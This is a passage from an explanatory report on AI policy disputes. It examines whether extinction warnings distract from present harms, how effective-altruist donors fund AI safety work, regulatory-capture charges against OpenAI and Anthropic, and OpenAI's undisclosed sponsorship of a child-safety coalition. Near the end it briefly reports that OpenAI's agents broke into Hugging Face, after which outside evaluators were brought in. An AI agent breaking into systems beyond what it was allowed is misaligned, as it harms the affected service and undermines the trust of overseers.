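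That sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission proposed to delay and loosen parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and argued for the changes on grounds of competitiveness and simpler rules. Kayser-Bril also writes that official documents used to leave societal collapse off their lists of AI risks, and gives an American example from 2016. A White House report from that year mentioned that superintelligent machines might lead to human extinction, but concluded that the possibility should have little effect on current policy. So he is right that official priorities changed. He offers no proof of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and used it.

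### The Zurich experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, each through five headlines with short lead texts, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

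Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" covered how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05.

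| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
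| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably lower any rating of immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised one. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than catastrophe.

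The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is awkward because the distraction argument predicts such a fall, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, where the published coefficient and unadjusted p-value suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones. They probably gave everything a high score or did not picture extinction when they read the question, since the ratings, taken literally, would make the end of humanity about as bad as job losses.

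A bigger difficulty is that participants rating risks don't have to choose between them. They can give both bias and extinction eight out of ten, while a committee chair with one free afternoon has to pick one. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of coverage. They read them in 2024, and a new experiment might start from a different level of fear, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described people outside the laboratories hearing such warnings as a safety alarm by September 2026. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more carefully than her title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

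### Do the premises hold?

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the people worried about extinction, searched public records for signs that the spring's warnings had harmed the critics, and found few. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or rose. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million in August 2023 and the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million, both more than it had given them before.

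Some of his evidence suggested that talk of extinction does draw attention from present harms. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects close to extinction. In his statistical model, more searches for existential risk were also associated with fewer for copyright, although he warned that the model probably left out other causes. The grants are weak evidence too, since foundations plan them months ahead.

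*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), draws partly on Grunewald's work. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, they examined whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, without any talk of extinction. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047.

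They concede that companies could use abstract talk about future systems to play down current harms. They also accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to stop a dangerous future system. Their analysis shows that critics have not established that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, but it does not rule this out. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute.

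Both sides use the comparison with tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril agrees with Swoboda and colleagues that companies normally play down the dangers of their products. He concludes that AI executives have found a cleverer trick in playing them up, while Swoboda and colleagues conclude that this would be risky, because frightened legislators regulate. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with both views. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a year later his company was fighting a bill that fear of catastrophe had helped to produce.

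The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied differently to Nature's editors. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote that the editors had dismissed warnings from leading scientists without having comparable expertise, and that nothing prevents a society from dealing with both kinds of risk.

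His principle changes what critics have to prove, though it does not refute the distraction argument. Moving some attention from hiring algorithms to extinction is easy to defend if the chance of extinction is one in ten, but indefensible if it is one in a billion. Grunewald reached a similar conclusion, suspecting that people who argue about distraction mostly disagree about the size of the risks.

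### Agendas, grants and legislators' time

Critics care more about what governments do than about survey ratings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, talks among rich democracies about advanced AI, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophe. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of AI but did not measure the agendas, so this claim rests on examples. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI harms in the global South, reports that a House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers.

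Evidence from counts of official documents is mixed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents covered security, robustness and governance failures more than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. This supports the complaint that officials prefer technical problems to social ones. But a rule about securing a government database has nothing to do with extinction, and the documents also gave little coverage to newer risks, such as those from interacting AI agents.

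In the states, talk of AI's benefits may draw attention from harms of every kind. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. Extinction is a small part of North American news about AI's risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks made up 6.7% of that coverage and societal risks 50.9%.

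Congressional hearings offer some support for the second premise. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Executives testified at all three general hearings in 2023, among them Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith. However, Congress often calls the heads of industries it may regulate. Two of the later hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", testified at the last hearing. Donors can also have influence out of public view. Politico reported in 2023 that donors worried about catastrophe were paying for AI advisers in congressional offices.

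None of these counts compares the periods before and after the 2023 letters, so they can't show whether talk of extinction crowded out attention to present harms. A good study would track hearings, bills and grants by topic across both periods, ideally alongside a country where the letters made less of an impression, but nobody seems to have done one.

Events since 2025 offer a rough test. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit that year. If fear of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, action should then have become easier, but in the United States it became harder. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on civil rights and safety testing. Colorado replaced its law against AI discrimination in 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department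 sued. Much else changed in those years, above all the presidency, but in these cases opponents of regulation weakened these protections directly. Musk, who owned xAI, had signed the pause letter, which fits the critics' distrust of him, although his company fought the law by suing rather than by drawing attention to extinction.

### Where the camps cooperate and where they refuse

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. A handful of authors provided most of the links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found several shared problems in a set of 3,555 papers and recommends that the two fields begin collaborating on those.

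Some writers have tried to combine concern about extinction with concern about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that harms from existing systems could make other existential risks worse, which would give people worried about extinction a reason to reduce those harms now. In the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan took the danger of extinction seriously and argued for talking about present harms as well.

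Campaigners have gone further than researchers in addressing both present harms and extinction risk. Encode works on both, and an economic justice group co-sponsored SB 1047 alongside the CAIS Action Fund. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker called the fear of extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Three years later she signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. She endorsed only the declaration's spirit, so her signature does not necessarily mean she changed her mind about extinction.

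Critics focused on present harms mostly refuse to join campaigns whose premise they reject. A campaign to ban superintelligence asks them to take seriously a prospect that many of them regard as marketing. DAIR objects even to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", arguing that they mislead users and shift responsibility from companies to machines. MIRI, by contrast, could welcome a law on training data and still think that it did not address the main danger.

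They also disagree about who should decide. DAIR wants a say for migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing material out of AI systems, and it distrusts academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. It treated the pause letter as part of the problem, even though it agreed with the letter about watermarks and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone.

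## Charges that supporters of regulation serve donors or their own business

Like DAIR, opponents of regulation distrust people because of who pays them. They make two charges against those who warn of catastrophe. One is that a few rich donors linked to effective altruism manufactured the concern. The other is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Opponents say AI companies ask for regulation because their rivals couldn't afford to comply with it.

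Accusers often combine the two charges, but the alleged motives differ. The donors may sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the companies are accused of wanting to make money. Both charges can be true. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that laws closing bars on Sundays benefited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold liquor while the bars were closed. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in June 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. The two charges need separate evidence, because proof that a donor paid the campaigners would not establish the executives' motives.

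### Fellows and think tanks

The donor charge reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped create Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

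Outside groups may legally pay fellows' salaries, and other organisations do so. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had several ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to its president.

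Those accused denied acting for profit. Moskovitz promised that returns from his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the OpenAI grant had bought no equity and that the programme officer had no financial interest in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had invited candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", though it expected no particular worldview. The document is consistent with Zwetsloot's denial, but people who apply to such a programme are unlikely to hold a representative range of views.

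A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of these groups had links to effective altruism. Those links are a poor guide to who funds a group, since only one of the three new groups she described had a clear financial link to Open Philanthropy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said that anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided its initial funding.

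A critic quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". It probably was, compared with what critics focused on AI's present harms could spend on staff in Congress, but that comparison leaves out the companies' own lobbyists. Meta alone spent about $19 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2023, more than six times Horizon's first grant.

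Some officials found this charge patronising. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that government staff had studied AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought officials were "somehow being duped" was wrong. His company, Gladstone AI, took no philanthropic money, but it sold AI testing and education to the government.

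### What the billion dollars includes

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who is in prison for fraud. She estimated their total spending on studying or reducing existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

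Weiss-Blatt explained part of the calculation in a post on X (copy at *Test Information Space*). Two summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, but neither included the $665 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received from Buterin. She added it to each total and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The post gives no years for these figures.

Both of Weiss-Blatt's totals mix the summaries' figures for funding in the field with the $665 million value of the tokens FLI received, most of which it had yet to spend. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, published on the forum LessWrong, estimated FLI's grants for AI safety in 2024 at $5 million. Without the tokens, both totals are below $1 billion.

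The LessWrong count defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and its examples of recipients include laboratories and institutes such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. By that definition, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 12% of all its giving. Matsakis had reported almost the same figure.

| Figure | What it counts | Years | Research grants |
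|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $3 million (Politico) | Open Philanthropy's money for the first Horizon fellows | Set aside in 2022 | None; it paid for fellowships |
| Over $330 million (Matsakis) | Open Philanthropy's spending to prevent harm from future AI | Up to October 2023, no starting year given | Not separated |
| About $336 million (*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*) | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | Since 2017 | Included, and the main subject of the count |
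| $500 million and $883 million (*Test Information Space*) | Two summaries of public data on the field | Not given | Not separated |
| Over $1 billion (Roytburg) | Money for studying or reducing existential risk, including FLI's tokens | Not given | Included |

By the end of 2025, total funding for the field had since reached about the billion dollars claimed. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 alone. Adding that to the LessWrong totals for Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's main fund and FTX's short-lived one gives more than $800 million, without counting FLI or any smaller donor. The same table expects Coefficient to give $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, which looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive,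 Alexander Berger, expected to give away $2 billion in total that year, half of it through the global health charity GiveWell, so $1 billion for AI safety would leave nothing for any other cause.

None of these counts separates advocacy from research, so they can't show how much donors spend on advocacy. A grant to study how a neural network works is research, even if the funder hopes the results will alarm people. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* includes "research and advocacy" for goals it favours, so the advocacy share is certainly more than zero. For comparison, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk came to $9–15 billion in 2023.

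### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid for the American public's distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

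The polling doesn't support this. The same percentages appear in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which took them from a 2024 multinational survey. Canada was at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, even though the donors had concentrated on Washington and, to a lesser extent, London and Brussels. China is also an odd baseline for organic opinion because its government censors the media and promotes AI.

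The timing also counts against Sacks's argument. Most of the earlier money paid for attempts to persuade experts and officials, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes online videos for the general public as a recent change of strategy. It quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complaining of a "massive awareness gap", which would not exist if the campaign had already frightened the country.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, and that these concerns are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". This is a good objection to the claim that donors created public distrust, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that they created the political campaign about extinction, because they paid for most of its early institutions. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", while Adelstein calls it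 fragmented. Her map can't settle this disagreement, since hundreds of groups may share funders and vocabulary without following a common plan.

Sacks was out of date in including Bankman-Fried. FTX's fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to the LessWrong count. The fund closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

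Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, arguing that the movement's founders cared about AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She cites posts from the movement's own forums. In 2013, for example, Yudkowsky said that causes other than existential risk mattered only insofar as they brought more people into "the actual plot". Another writer advised the movement's careers service to talk about lives saved in public and about extinction with committed members.

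These posts show that some influential members wanted to keep AI in the background, but not that the work on poverty was a pretence. By the LessWrong count, Open Philanthropy had spent 88% of its money on things other than AI safety, much more than a donor would need to spend on a respectable cover. It also openly named AI as a priority in 2016.

Versions of the charge keep appearing. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objected that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Open Philanthropy and FLI, pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and *Time*. In August 2026, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* pointed out that over 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic staff had just asked the White House to slow their companies down, and that stock market listings could soon release well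 over $100 billion that shareholders have pledged to charity.

### One grant and four questions

A charge about funding usually raises four questions: whether the money is real, whether anyone disclosed it, whether it shaped the recipient's position, and whether the recipient's argument stands without it. People tend to prove that the money is real and assume the rest. Enough is on record about the RAND Corporation, one of Politico's best examples, to examine all four questions.

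RAND is a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, was promoting a detailed plan for Congress to license advanced AI systems. He told contacts at the Omidyar Network that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

Open Philanthropy did give RAND $5.5 million that same month for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he chose. He later joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and RAND described him as "financially disinterested" in that role.

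The funding was disclosed more fully than the lobbying. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and its website lists another gift to RAND along with the projects Matheny spent it on. But Alstott asked the recipients of his plan to keep it, and his name, "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said this was because the plan was not final. The public could have found the grant but would not have known what a RAND employee was telling Congress. Congressional aides who received the plan would have had to look up the grant themselves.

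Nobody has shown that the money shaped RAND's position. RAND's spokesman said strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Matheny had worked on AI risk for years before these grants, first as founding director of a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy also funded. He probably got the money because he already agreed with the donor. Not everyone at RAND shared the donor's views. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" to AI policy. Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a donor saw it, or a consistent difference between the conclusions of RAND's AI research funded by the donor and those of its other AI research.

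Donors can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind. If they pay ten people who already favour licensing, and nobody pays the ten who oppose it, legislators will hear mostly from the first group. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wanted Congress to address bias and privacy, made this complaint to Politico. She found the donors' network more organised and more uniform in its ideas than her own allies.

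The case for licensing doesn't depend on RAND's funding. Its main premises are that a sufficiently capable model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that a government can't undo the damage by punishing the developer afterwards. Scientists can test the first premise, and anyone can assess the second. Raji's reply that only a few firms could handle a licensing regime doesn't depend on RAND's funding either. The grant helps explain why 40 staff members heard about licensing that spring, but it isn't evidence for or against the policy.

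### From Altman's licence to Sacks's attack on Anthropic

Raji's reply is a form of the capture argument, which the economist George Stigler made in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for firms that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Licences are especially effective at this because a newcomer has to pay for one before making any sales.

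Altman became the best-known target of this argument after he told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Companies rarely ask for such regulation, and many people suspected that he wanted to protect OpenAI's lead. The Nation wrote that his proposal "just so happens to protect incumbents".

Altman had told the senators that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. Two days later he wrote that regulatory capture was bad and that models below the threshold should be left alone. Levine defended rules on frontier models in general on similar grounds, saying they would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources". But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought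 any limit on who could work on risky AI would favour the companies already in front.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit a long campaign for licensing. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If he had proposed licensing to keep out competitors, he dropped the plan even though OpenAI by then had more to protect. A less flattering explanation would also fit: supporting regulation in general carries little risk for a company, which can still fight the bills that might pass.

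In October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about why Clark was afraid of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered in a public statement a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He said the company preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Clark had already opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

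Anthropic does have something to gain, since it sells partly on a reputation for safety. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* uses Amodei's January essay as its example of warnings that double as advertising. A law requiring every large developer to publish a safety framework would also have cost Anthropic less than most, because it had already published one. Neither point shows that its fears are insincere. Similarly, Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat it was wrong to assume "purely cynical business calculations" behind proposals to secure model weights.

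### Whom the bills cover

The text of a bill is better evidence about regulatory capture than anyone's motives, because a rule can shut out small competitors only if it applies to them.

| Proposal | What brings a developer or user under it | Main duty | Who that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 (never enacted) | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or high-risk uses; no size threshold | Obtain a licence | Possibly small firms too |
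| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | A model that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, off switch, liability | Firms that can spend $100 million on one model |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | A handful of the largest developers |
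| RAISE Act, New York, as revised (from 2027) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Nearly the same firms |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 (replaced in 2026) | AI used in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters; some relief for firms with under 50 staff | Assess and reduce discrimination | Many ordinary businesses |

Raji and Venkatasubramanian had a strong case in 2023, because the licensing framework then before the Senate had no size threshold. A start-up could not have known whether it needed a licence, and a licensing office gives established firms a place to lobby against newcomers. Levine's defence applies much better to the later frontier laws than to the 2023 framework.

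Sacks's charge fits SB 53 poorly. In the month Sacks made it, Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $7 billion, about 14 times the threshold for the law's heaviest duties, so those duties applied to Anthropic. They would not apply to a laboratory with no sales, even if it had raised billions from investors. Colorado's law was a much greater burden for small firms, but it arose from concern about discrimination, and no public evidence ties Anthropic to it.

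The law could still favour some large firms over others. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold, 0.07% for Anthropic in October 2025, and about 0.001% for Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024. The burden would be greatest for the smallest developers covered, though 1% of revenue would hardly drive them out of business. Google and Meta had the least to fear, and both had opposed SB 1047. Anyone who argues that big companies want regulation to crush small ones has to explain why most of the big companies keep fighting it.

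Two other versions of the argument are stronger. First, the thresholds may not last. Computing gets cheaper, so more developers will pass 10²⁶ operations each year, and a legislature can lower a revenue limit at any time. Second, supporters now ask for more than disclosure. Anthropic wants governments eventually to have the power to block dangerous models, which would work more like Altman's licence than like SB 53 because an official could stop a newcomer's product. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks renewed the charge on a podcast in August, arguing that proposed frameworks would benefit incumbents and might give China the lead. Whether he is right about them depends on where the thresholds are set and who runs the tests.

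### When a funder is evidence

The people who make these charges have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of Leading the Future, invests in AI companies, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he had kept hundreds of AI-related investments while shaping the government's AI policy. He denied any conflict of interest. Emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) reproduces part of that report, in which Bannon calls him a quintessential example of ethical conflicts. Weiss-Blatt wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* with authors from R Street and the Abundance Institute, think tanks that favour light regulation. Almost everyone in this dispute has financial or ideological ties, and those ties are not enough to refute their arguments.

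A speaker's financial interests matter more when the audience has to take a claim on trust. Anyone can read SB 53 and see whom it covers, so the finances of someone who cites its $500 million threshold are irrelevant. But outsiders can't check a company's claim that an unreleased model is dangerous or safe, so the company's interests are a good reason to doubt it.

A warning from someone paid to warn provides almost no evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent tester would raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, about 20% of safe ones. If this tester raises the alarm, the senator should raise the estimate to about 31%. A paid advocate might raise the alarm about 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. After that warning, the chance is about 10.5%, so the senator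 has no reason to go below the original 10%. Likewise, reassurance from someone paid to reassure provides almost no evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger.

By this reasoning, statements that go against the speaker's interest are the most informative. The employees who asked for their own companies to slow down are therefore more credible than executives whose warnings also advertise the product. But many of these employees expect to be rich whether or not anyone slows down, so their request is not clearly against their interest.

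The problem is hardest for groups that inspect AI companies, because their reports depend on access the public doesn't have. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW, so Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for its budget.

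Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Anthropic's own people will soon be funding the organisations meant to oversee it. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if an evaluator's donors hold shares in the company it inspects, a damaging report could reduce the value of the evaluator's future grants. Readers would need to know both who those donors are and what they own, which a public list of grants does not show.

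## Undisclosed sponsors and accusations of astroturfing

Several campaigns in 2026 did not tell their audiences the name of any donor, and journalists and rival campaigners accused groups in both coalitions of astroturfing. To prove the charge, accusers must show both who was behind a campaign and what it told its audience, and they usually have better evidence for one than for the other.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

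In 2025 Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. James Steyer, the group's founder, then filed a ballot initiative to put the protections to voters, and OpenAI filed a rival one.

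On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to work out which users are children, stop advertising aimed at them and submit to independent safety audits. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and welcomed "OpenAI's full support". OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, more than three times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. OpenAI's support for the Act itself was therefore public.

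Other child-safety and technology groups disliked the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two of them objected that it protected children only from "severe harms", a term defined to exclude emotional distress. John Bennett, director of one of the groups, added that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the law once voters had approved it. After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. But in March EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, because it would limit families' ability to sue. At the time, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

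That same month, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had supplied all of the coalition's money. The messages to these groups and the marketing on the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's summary, *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and at least two organisations left when they found out, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. One anonymous non-profit leader would not call the emails outright lies but did call them "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, director of FairPlay for Kids, discovered OpenAI's role before signing and refused to join.

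Many of these people must have known that OpenAI backed the Act, since the company had announced its support and some of the groups were fighting the Act, but they did not know that OpenAI was also behind the coalition asking for their names. An endorsement from a children's charity is useful to a company mainly because legislators believe the charity is independent of it. The priorities were vague and mostly uncontroversial, so a busy director could easily sign without asking who had written them. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area story which reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. That wording could also mislead television viewers into thinking the company had decided to help an existing group.

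The evidence about money is strong because the coalition is a political action committee and must report its donors to the state. The evidence about the emails comes from one newspaper's interviews, but several recipients gave similar accounts. Nobody has published proof of why OpenAI's name was missing, and the company did not reply to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also points out that Altman is involved in an age-verification business that might profit from the Act. Profit as a motive is a guess, and OpenAI had a more obvious reason to want a say in the law, since it runs the best-known chatbot.

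This case meets the definition of astroturfing because OpenAI set up and paid for a coalition that appeared to be a gathering of concerned organisations, and some of those organisations learned from a reporter that OpenAI was the sponsor. The organisations were real, which made their names valuable to the coalition.

### Build American AI's creators and anonymous accounts

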